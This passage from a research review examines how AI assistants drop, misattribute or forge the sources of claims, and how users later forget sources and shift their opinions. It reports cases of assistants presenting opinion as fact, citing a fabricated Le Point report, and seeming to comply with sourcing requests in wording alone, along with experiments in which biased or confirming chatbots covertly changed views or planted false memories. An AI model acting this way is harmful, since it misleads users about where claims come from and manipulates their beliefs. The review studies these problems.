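Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about the American TikTok ban and asked them questions a reporter might ask. In the answers, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift". Sometimes an answer included a phrase such as "is seen as", which shows that somebody holds the view but not who.

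An answer can also attribute a claim to a speaker but leave out the speaker's interest in the matter. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, includes a Perplexity answer about why President Zelensky doesn't wear suits. The answer quoted a "commentator" without disclosing that he was a cousin of the US Vice President, JD Vance. A reader who checked only that the quotation had a speaker would not have noticed the omission.

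In two clear cases, Copilot presented opinion as fact. It told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. When Radio-Canada asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists have refuted it. The tariff answer resembles the rent case because Copilot presented a government's account of its own policy as neutral information.

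The toolkit's example of merged voices is a Perplexity answer about why Ukraine can't join NATO. It included the claims that a country cannot join during a war and that possible membership was a reason for Russia's invasion, without making clear that these were the positions of opposing sides. In another case, Copilot drew on a radio debate about Chinese exports and reported only one of the two views, so the reader could not tell there had been a debate.

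An unsourced claim can gain credibility from a source cited near it. Perplexity named five of President Putin's children without a source, then cited the Canadian broadcaster CBC later in the same answer. CBC's reviewer worried that people would assume the names came from CBC too. An assistant can also credit the wrong source explicitly. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and forest fires by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. That example wasn't partisan, but the same mistake would present what a party told ZDF as ZDF's own claim.

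### The *Le Point* report that never existed

The best-documented case of a false origin comes from NPR and NewsGuard's July 2026 test of state-backed false stories. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI answered that the claim came from a 2025 report by the French magazine *Le Point*, and described what the magazine had supposedly reported. *Le Point* had published no such story. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread the video.

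Meta AI named a source in the text, as people usually ask assistants to do, but the attribution to *Le Point* was forged. This can be worse than giving no source. A reader who started at even odds and trusted *Le Point* as much as the statistics office in the earlier example would end up about 95 per cent confident. If she had known that the only source was a propaganda video, she should have stayed close to 50 per cent.

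The answer did include a caution that Meta AI had found no official French or Ukrainian confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays. It appeared in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and again at the end. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher who commented on the test, thought this was better than nothing but doubted that it helped much after a reader had scrolled through so much disinformation. The caution also came after the message, an order that made a sleeper effect more likely in the laboratory.

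The assistant also gave the wrong caution. It warned that officials had not confirmed the magazine's report, but readers needed to know that there was no report. A careful reader might have concluded that *Le Point* had a scoop. NPR did not count the answer as a successful debunking. This single answer shows that an assistant can repeat a forged origin, but not how often this happens.

### How often attribution and caution disappear

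No published audit seems to have counted how often assistants drop the name of an interested source. The closest large audit is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in the early summer of 2025. They found a significant problem with telling opinion from fact in 6 per cent of the answers, a category that included crediting an opinion to the wrong person. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had a significant problem with the quotations. ChatGPT, for instance, credited Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the phrase to his economy minister.

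The 6 per cent figure is probably too low for political questions. The 30 questions included how many countries would host the football World Cup, which leaves little room for opinion, and the rate varied from 1 to 17 per cent between broadcasters. But assistants were also improving. In the BBC's own reviews, the share of answers with this problem fell from 12 to 3 per cent in about six months, although the two rounds used slightly different methods. The companies have since replaced the models that produced these answers.

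Problems with sources were much more common, at 31 per cent of answers, largely because of Gemini. In 54 per cent of Gemini's answers, reviewers found phrases such as "according to Radio France" with no link or a link to some other site. No other assistant exceeded 4 per cent. Every question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do, and this may partly explain the result. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was complying only in its wording.

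Hagar and colleagues found errors in 12 of 40 answers, but they did not count attribution drift separately, and a single researcher marked the answers.

There is more systematic evidence on hedges, words such as "may" and "suggests" that limit a claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings. A sixth model then compared the certainty of each original and its rewrite, without being told which was which. Simple paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the sentences, depending on the model. Rewriting them in the style of *The New York Times* changed 44 to 75 per cent. Across the study's tasks, most models were one and a half to two times as likely to increase a claim's certainty as to reduce it.

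These percentages include slight shifts. Human readers who made the same comparisons often disagreed with one another, though the judging model matched their average verdict better than a typical reader did. People distort findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30 per cent of scientific findings were exaggerated in media coverage.

In the newspaper versions, Claude and Gemini often wrote that "researchers have" discovered something where the original had been tentative. An answer can therefore attribute a claim to someone but leave out their doubts. Calling people "researchers" also makes them sound more credible than they should if they work for a campaign.

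The distortion can build up when one model rewrites another's text. In a second set of sentences, from radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. The increase was slower than it would have been if each paraphrase had carried a fresh 20 per cent risk, which would have affected 67 per cent after five. An estimate that reaches an assistant through an AI-written website has already been paraphrased by a model at least once. Instructions to preserve the original certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

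Informal hedges may be more likely to disappear than formal ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when a model shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos, it mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones held steady or became slightly more common. If this applies more widely, a politician's offhand "I'd guess about 30 per cent" is more likely to lose its hedge than a statistician's "the estimate is subject to revision".

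### An audit of Canadian news

In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) measured how often assistants name the newsrooms they rely on. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, first without web search and then with it.

For the first part, they asked eight models, a cheap one and a flagship from each company, about 2,267 Canadian news stories and collected 18,134 answers. When a story predated the end of a model's training, 74 per cent of answers showed at least partial knowledge of it. Of those answers, 92 per cent gave no source, not even a phrase like "Canadian media reported".

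This is expected, since the models keep no index of where they learned things, and a source named from memory might have been wrong. The researchers had also instructed the models to be concise, which probably discouraged attribution. When the models did name outlets, they usually lacked an answer and were suggesting where to look. They made 6,845 such recommendations and named an outlet as a source 761 times.

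The second part used 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026. Bridgman and Owen asked the four cheaper models about the subject of each article without mentioning the outlet or asking for sources. Of the 560 answers, 52 per cent linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 per cent named a Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, 1 to 16 per cent named the outlet that had published the article. Leaving out that outlet was not always a failure, since an assistant may have found the same story elsewhere.

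Assistants that often linked to sources did not necessarily name them often. Gemini linked to a Canadian site in 69 per cent of its answers and named a Canadian source in 2 per cent, whereas ChatGPT linked to one in 29 per cent and named one in 54 per cent.

When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74 to 97 per cent of answers. Bridgman and Owen take this as proof that attribution is a design choice. They are probably right that developers could get models to attribute more often, but a model that repeats a name from the question has not had to identify the source, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could name one the user doesn't already know.

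The researchers queried the models through an API, the interface that programmers use, which lacks some of the instructions and search features of the public products. As a check, they typed ten questions into the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude. With search off, neither named a Canadian outlet as a source. With search on, ChatGPT cited Canadian outlets effectively, and Claude did better than in any other set-up. The main figures may therefore understate how well the public products perform when they search the web, though five questions are too few to be sure. The test did not include Google's AI summaries. The researchers also report that a trial with 407 answers from flagship models found no significant differences from the cheaper ones, but their own statistics show a clear difference in how often the models linked to Canadian sites.

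In one of the hand-typed tests, Claude gave facts from the *Toronto Star*'s reporting on a cancelled condominium project but credited them to *Toronto Life*, a free secondary source. A reader who checked *Toronto Life* would have found the facts there. If the claims had come from a campaign office instead of the *Star*, crediting them to *Toronto Life* would have laundered them.

The audit measured whether answers credited newsrooms, not whether they named the people those newsrooms quoted. An answer that named CBC but left out the party CBC had quoted would count as a success, so the 28 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often answers preserve a claim's partisan origin. It does suggest that readers who don't open links will often see no source at all.

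### When sources disagree

If the party's page gives a figure of 31 per cent and the statistics office gives 19, the assistant has to pick one or report both. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied such conflicts in 13 open-weight models. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which version was right, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. They measured a model's preference for a source by how much the probability it gave to an answer changed when the sources were added. If that probability rises from 50 to 70 per cent when the answer comes from a government agency and its rival from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

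The models did respond to the source of a claim. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and overall they preferred government most. But the newspapers were fictional, so the models had only names like "The Springfield Herald" to go on. A party that called its website the "City Herald" might get the same benefit.

Ranking government sources first is sensible when the source is a statistics office, but it works poorly when the government has a stake in the claim, as with the state media that many answers draw on. Schuster and colleagues note that interest groups can capture institutions, and they do not recommend any fixed ranking.

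Repetition reversed the ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models preferred it to the government's single table, an average shift of about 30 points. Two tables from two different users had a similar effect, with a shift of 34 points. But when a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. Repeating the text had much more effect than increasing the number of people behind it. Five websites that copy one campaign page could therefore mislead an assistant much as they mislead a person.

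Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Giving one small model extra training, together with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79 per cent. These results all come from multiple-choice questions about tidy tables, which the models answered without reasoning step by step, so commercial assistants may do better with real web pages.

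Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. The replies mostly matched the models' behavior, but clearly contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons. A third of chatbot news users ask for a verdict on a source, and that verdict may not reflect how much weight the source had in the answer they have just read.

Relevance clearly affects which passages models favour, but it is harder to say whether it matters more than credibility, because the studies cited here don't measure the two in the same test. Earlier research, summarised by Schuster and colleagues, found that models favour passages that closely match the question, agree with what the models learned in training, or contain frequently repeated information. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) used 2,208 paragraphs from the web to study relevance and style, but not the identity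 of the source. Relevance should favour the party in the rent case, because a campaign page about rents under the present council fits the woman's question better than a general table of housing statistics.

Asking a model to consider its sources' trustworthiness first may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) introduces a measure of how models handle contradictory documents, which treats all documents as equally reliable. In a small trial in the paper, a model judged the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting its answers, and its score on a test of truthfulness rose from 85.03 to 85.19. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a newer benchmark built on fictional scenarios, warns that its scores reflect attention to sources, which does not guarantee a correct answer.

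Even when a model gives some sources more weight than others, the reader may not be able to tell. In the EBU and BBC study, reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that assistants present social media posts, think tanks and personal blogs alongside established news organisations with no sign that they differ in credibility.

### When synthesis reveals an origin

Combining sources can also reveal a claim's hidden origin. When the NPR and NewsGuard researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, Gemini replied that the claim "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign" meant to deflect blame. ChatGPT traced the inflated figures for the Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media. Someone who read only a page repeating either story would not have learned where it came from.

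An assistant can also find a rebuttal that the reader would have missed. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. He said an assistant found the debunking and summarised it for him in English. For the rent figure, a good answer would name the party, give the official series beside the party's number and point out that the party had chosen the starting date.

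This depends on someone having published the rebuttal. In a working paper, Wack finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. It can also depend on what the user asks. Caulfield usually gets a better answer when he asks the assistant to re-examine the evidence and sources and summarise them, though he recommends this from experience, not a controlled test.

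## What people remember and believe after reading an AI answer

Suppose an AI assistant writes "rents have risen 31 per cent, according to the opposition party". The reader still has to notice the party's name, remember it, and take it into account when she recalls the figure a month later. Older research suggests that she may well fail, but participants in those studies read articles, headlines and statements shown next to faces rather than AI answers. Experiments on memory after using AI are few and recent, and most of them test a related question, such as whether people can tell a chatbot's ideas from their own.

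### Remembering that an AI supplied a statement

*Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), a small study from the University of Mannheim, comes closest. It tested whether people note, without prompting, that a statement came from an AI rather than a human author. 101 German speakers imagined preparing for a pub quiz by looking things up online. They read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content (such as ChatGPT) and three with human-written content (such as Wikipedia). They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. After a filler task, they took a surprise test that mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones, and for each statement they said either that it was new or which website it had come from.

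Wrong answers can show what people partly remember about a source. Someone who has forgotten the website but remembers that it was an AI will confuse ChatGPT with Gemini more often than with Wikipedia. But a person who remembers nothing may also say "Gemini", so the researchers couldn't just count these errors. They used a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates a probability for each step. It is a larger model of the same kind as the one with *d* and *g*, which separates remembering a party from guessing it.

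In this model, a person who sees an old statement recognises it with probability *D*. If she does, she remembers the exact website with probability *c*. If she doesn't remember the website, she remembers whether it was an AI or a human one with probability *d*, and then picks at random among the three websites of that kind. If she doesn't remember that either, she guesses "AI" with probability *a* and again picks one of three. A person who doesn't recognise a statement calls it old anyway with probability *b*, and guesses the website in the same way.

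| Step | AI websites | Human websites |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the statement (*D*) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Remembering the exact website (*c*) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Remembering only the kind of website (*d*) | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Calling an unrecognised statement old (*b*) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Guessing "AI" when the source is gone (*a*) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

When people said they had seen a statement from an AI website before, they picked the right website about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. For example, a participant who recognises a statement from ChatGPT remembers the website 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, she guesses "AI" with probability 0.51 and then has a one in three chance of choosing ChatGPT, which gives 0.17. Her overall chance of being right is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.17, or about 0.18. Including the statements that people called old without recognising them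 hardly changes the result. The same calculation gives 22 per cent for the human websites.

After only a filler task, people recognised most of the statements but had almost no idea where they came from. Estimated source memory was zero for AI websites (standard error 0.06) and 0.12 for human ones (standard error 0.05), a difference that could be chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that people forget AI sources more readily than human ones.

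Metzger and colleagues caution that participants may not have paid attention to sources of any kind, since they also remembered individual websites very poorly. The pub quiz story gave them no reason to pay attention to sources. The Düsseldorf students were better at remembering the labels on product claims, but they had only two labels to keep apart, and rating each claim's credibility probably made them look at the label. The Mannheim team plans a follow-up with more prominent sources.

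The experiment also concerns only the website where people read a claim, not a party behind the claim. The result is still discouraging, because each statement had only one source, whose website framed it on the screen. In an assistant's answer, a party's name is a few words in a paragraph that may mention three other organizations. But people may care more about who is behind a claim than about whether they read it in ChatGPT or Gemini. The researchers used trivia, tested people the same day, and did not measure belief.

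### Mistaking the assistant's ideas for one's own

People who work with a chatbot can even forget that it was involved. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 adults in Britain and the United States to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants gave five ideas per problem, each a few keywords long. They thought of the ideas themselves for half of the problems and copied them from a chatbot for the other half. They then expanded every idea into a sentence, writing half of the sentences themselves and taking the other half from the chatbot.

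About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether the idea, and then the wording, had been their own or the AI's. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often participants were right.

| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
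| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they claimed it as their own 62 per cent of the time. Blind guessing would have produced 50 per cent, so forgetting and guessing can't fully explain the result. The likely reason is that the test showed them the sentence but not the original keywords. More than half said they had judged by writing style, and a sentence in their own style would suggest that the idea was theirs too. They inferred the source from what seemed to fit, much as the Düsseldorf students attributed believable claims to the testing institute.

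Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a multinomial model, which estimated that participants who recognised an item remembered who had supplied the idea 39 per cent of the time and who had written the sentence 62 per cent of the time. When they had forgotten, they tended to guess that the idea was their own and the sentence was the AI's. The researchers caution that these figures are averages, because the model did not account for some items giving away more about their source than others.

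Across the whole test, participants overestimated their accuracy by about 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. For ideas that came from the AI but that participants had put into their own words, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and did not predict whether they were right.

This matters when someone repeats a claim. The woman at the dinner puts the assistant's answer in her own words, something like "rents have gone up by nearly a third under this council", and after a few such conversations she may feel that she worked it out herself. She would then have no reason to distrust it as a party's claim. The experiment does not show that this happens with factual claims, since nobody in it looked up a statistic, and a precise number is harder to mistake for one's own idea than a suggestion about plastic waste. An interpretation, such as the view that the council caused the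 rise, seems more at risk.

### Mistaking a chatbot's claims for the original's

People can also misremember an assistant's claim as coming from a better source. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group did nothing more with the article. The others read an AI-generated summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and in each case the AI was either honest or mixed false details with true ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

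The people who talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and the fewest true ones. They were also the least confident in their answers, so the chatbot seems to have muddled their memory of the article as well as adding false points to it.

Accounts differ on the effect of the misleading summary, the version most like an ordinary AI answer. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Both can be right, because an average can rise without the change being statistically significant. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

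The researchers call these errors false memories, but they are also errors about sources. Someone who says a point was in the article, when only the AI mentioned it, gives the AI's claim the article's authority. In the rent case, the woman would make this error if she read a newspaper report about housing, asked an assistant about it, and later remembered the party's figure as the newspaper's. Some participants may not have misremembered anything, though. A summary is supposed to contain only what the article says, so someone who trusted it could reasonably infer that the point was in the article.

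That test came straight after the conversation, but in an earlier experiment, the same group also tested people's memory a week later. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. All but a control group then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five asked about a security camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. The questions came in a written survey, from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from a chatbot that used a language model to confirm and elaborate on whatever the person answered. The table shows the share of the five false details that people accepted when the researchers tested their memory.

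| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

False memories in the confirming chatbot group stayed about the same. The control and survey groups had significantly more false memories than on the first test, perhaps because their memory of the video had weakened and the first test had made the false details familiar. This narrowed the gap between the confirming chatbot and control groups from about 26 points to 16, even though the chatbot group had not improved.

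Chan's chatbot praised people for wrong answers, unlike an assistant summarising pages about rents. The closest everyday parallel is an assistant that replies agreeably to a user's leading question.

### Learning from summaries and learning from links

Reading a summary also leaves people with less to remember. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) describes seven studies she ran with Jin Ho Yun. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, a summary of the research, reports 10,462 participants. In most of the studies, people learned about a topic from either an AI chatbot or ordinary search results, then used what they had learned to write advice for a friend.

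People who had used the chatbot wrote less informative advice. This also happened when the researchers gave both groups the same facts, so it was not simply because the chatbot gave them less information. It was probably because people who read several pages have to choose what matters and fit it together, while a summary does this for the reader. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, adding links did not solve the problem. In a study of about 800 people using a version of ChatGPT with web links, only about one in four clicked on any.

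The researchers did not test memory for sources, but their explanation suggests that summaries could weaken it. A person who reads one summary instead of opening three pages has one occasion to remember instead of three, so she should find it harder to say later which source supplied the 31 per cent.

The other consequence works against the party. People remember a claim longer, and are more likely to show a sleeper effect, if they have thought about the arguments for it. If a summary discourages such thought, readers may forget the party's message as well as its name. A short, striking number is probably easier to remember without much thought than an argument is, so this would favour claims like "31 per cent" over a reasoned case against the council.

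### Opinions that shift without the reader noticing

Other experiments measured whether political bias in an AI changed what people thought, and whether they noticed it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The researchers had instructed it to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral, without telling the participants.

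In one task, people used a chatbot to learn about obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the Lacey Act of 1900 (an American conservation law). They used it much as people use an assistant or a search engine. About 81 per cent began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6 per cent asked for the chatbot's opinion.

Their opinions still shifted. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a more favourable shift than Democrats who used the neutral one. The liberal chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans less favourable. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal one had no more effect than the neutral one, which had also moved people in a liberal direction. In the other task,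 which was to divide a city budget, Democrats who discussed it with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

Of the people given a biased chatbot, 54 per cent in each party recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in opinion change between them and the people who had not noticed. This would matter a great deal if it held up, because noticing a bias should help people discount it.

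There are good reasons for caution, some of which the researchers give. Only about a hundred people noticed the bias, so the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect. The researchers also waited until after the conversation to ask people whether they had noticed it. People who got the most heavily slanted answers were probably more likely to notice the slant, but those answers may also have been the most persuasive, which could have hidden any protective effect of noticing. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign who learns about the bias.

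Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University built a word processor that suggested how to continue a sentence. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total and were published in *Science Advances*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote without help, some received biased AI suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. On a five-point scale, people who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote without help. The suggestions had more effect than the list of arguments. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggestions.

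Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while those of a control group did not. Warning some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

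In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave people a writing assistant that generated text arguing that social media was either good or bad for society. Among the 1,506 participants, the assistant influenced both their essays and the opinions they gave afterwards.

Researchers don't know why the suggestions are so effective. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it. The first explanation would fit the results on the AI memory gap, in which people mistook the chatbot's ideas for their own after putting them into words. But neither explanation easily accounts for the people who rejected every suggestion, unless reading the suggestions still changed what they wrote.

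These results fit poorly with the sleeper effect, in which people first discount a claim because of its source and the discount later fades. People who don't notice a bias, or who notice it and change their minds anyway, haven't discounted the claim to begin with. However, these experiments tested biased assistants. A person who isn't bothered by a chatbot's slant may still be wary of a figure when she learns that a party published it.

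### How long AI persuasion lasts

Nearly all of these studies measured opinions within minutes. *Talk2AI (2026)*, a dataset of people's conversations with four AI models over four weeks, also notes that research on AI persuasion often stops after a single conversation. A few researchers contacted participants again later and mostly found that the effect had faded but not disappeared.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The researchers had AI models and human persuaders argue for positions on British policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI moved people 12.9 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers contacted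 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped to 1.9 points, about a seventh of the original.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI (2025)* reports an earlier follow-up with a similar design, in which 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o. If the effect had kept fading at that monthly rate, less than 2 per cent would have been left after five months. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different models, but it suggests that most of the influence fades within weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer.

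In the 2026 study, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster. People are somewhat worse at remembering who stated a fact than who stated an opinion, so the material that persuades them best may also be the kind whose source they forget most easily. None of these studies tested that. The AI was also trying to persuade people, which an assistant answering a question about rents normally isn't.

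Influence on moral attitudes and on how people see their own knowledge has lasted better, though the studies covered shorter periods. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue (2026)* describes conversations meant to make people more aware that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was the same after 14 days as on the first day. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality (2026)* compared a chatbot that reasoned from moral rules with one that reasoned from consequences. Two weeks later, the rule-based chatbot had lost some of its influence, while the influence of the other had not fallen by a statistically significant amount.

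Only one of these follow-ups reports that an effect grew. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to make them more lenient if they had been strict, and stricter if they had been lenient. They discussed four others with a chatbot that avoided the moral question. An index of how far people had moved in the intended direction rose from 0.087 right after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, when 47 of them returned.

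Teng and colleagues write that the influence strengthened, but most of the rise is probably not due to the chatbot. The same index also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, for the cases in which nobody had tried to persuade the participants, so the difference between the two sets of cases grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. When the researchers compared the moral ratings themselves, they found no significant change in either direction between the first day and the follow-up.

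Even a clear rise would not have been a sleeper effect, because participants had no reason to distrust the chatbot, which they rated about as convincing and likeable as the neutral one. None of these follow-ups gave people a discounting cue and waited for it to wear off, so they are no evidence against the effect either. They show how the influence of an AI's message fades when people accept it from the start. If only about 40 per cent of that influence remains after a month, a reader who doubted the message at first and has forgotten her doubts by then can recover at most that much.

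### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave people partisan claims in an assistant's words and then measured, after a delay, both whether they believed the claims and whether they remembered who had made them. The methods for such an experiment exist, and combining them would show at what point the source of a claim is lost.

Four groups of participants would each read a different version of a text about a local issue. One version would be the party's own article, with its name at the top. The other three would be an assistant's answers containing the same claim. One would name the party in the sentence that makes the claim, one would have only a small link there to the party's page, and one would have neither. Half of each group would answer questions immediately and the other half after four weeks. No one should be tested twice, because an early test would remind participants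 of the source and make them think about accuracy, which weakens the illusory truth effect. A fifth group would read nothing about the issue, to show how opinions drift on their own.

The claims should be true, unfamiliar and drawn from parties on both sides, so that each reader sees some from a party she distrusts. The researchers would first ask how likely she thinks the claim is to be true, and then where it came from, because a question about the source could revive her doubts. They would need to ask both where she read the claim and who first made it. A reader who answers "ChatGPT" to both questions remembers the assistant but has forgotten which party made the claim.

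The version without any source also shows how often people guess the party's name, since its readers cannot remember it from the answer. Let *g* be the share of these readers who name the party, and *p* the share who name it after reading the version that mentioned it. The probability of truly remembering is then (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). If 40 per cent of those who saw the name give it after four weeks, and 25 per cent of those who never saw it do too, then 0.15 / 0.75, or 20 per cent, of those who saw it truly remember it.

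The table sets out what different hypotheses predict. They don't exclude one another, and several could be true at once.

| Hypothesis | At once | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens in the answer | Readers of the version without a source cannot name the party and believe the claim more than readers of the article. Naming the party in the answer removes both differences. | Readers who saw the name still do better than those who did not. |
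| Readers overlook links | Readers of the version with a link remember and believe the same things as readers of the version without a source. | They still do. |
| Readers notice the party, then forget it | Readers who saw the name give it correctly and doubt the claim. | They name the party hardly more often than guessing would produce, and believe the claim about as much as everyone else. |
| An absolute sleeper effect occurs | Readers who saw the name doubt the claim. | They believe it more than similar readers did at the start, and the rise is larger than in the group that read nothing. |
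| The assistant lends the claim its own credibility | Readers of the answer that names the party believe the claim more than readers of the article, though both groups know who made it. | The difference remains, or grows if people remember the assistant better than the party. |
| A believable claim acquires a better source | Few readers who saw the name credit the claim to anyone else. | Readers who have forgotten the party credit the statistics office more often than a rival campaign group. |

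Belief among readers who saw the party's name could catch up with belief among the others only because the others' belief had faded, which would be a relative sleeper effect. To give an absolute effect a better chance of appearing, the researchers could add a version in which readers learn about the party on a later screen, the order that worked best in the older experiments. They could also remind some people of the party just before the delayed questions. If the reminder restored their doubts, it would show that the origin still matters to people when they remember it.

 

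The Mannheim result and the experiments on facts and opinions suggest that many readers would forget the party's name within four weeks even if the answer had stated it. Judging by the older research, any absolute sleeper effect would probably be small, so detecting it would require a large experiment.

To detect a sleeper effect, researchers would compare one group's change over time with another's, using averages from four separate sets of people. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an extra rise of *e* standard deviations, each set needs about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *e*² people. A rise of 0.25, typical of the most favourable conditions in the older experiments, would take about 500 people per set, or 5,000 for the five groups at both times. A rise of 0.09, the average when an untrustworthy source came last, would take about 3,900 per set, or 39,000 in all. Showing each person several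 claims would reduce these numbers. A study of 5,000 people is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 7,000 people take part in conversations. The need for samples closer to 39,000 may explain why the effect is still so hard to confirm, although psychologists have discussed it since 1949.

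## Citations: whether readers use them and what they do to trust

One version of the answer in the proposed experiment credits the party only through a small link. Bridgman and Owen found that real assistants often do the same in tests on Canadian news. When the text of an answer doesn't name its source, the link is the reader's only clue to where a claim came from.

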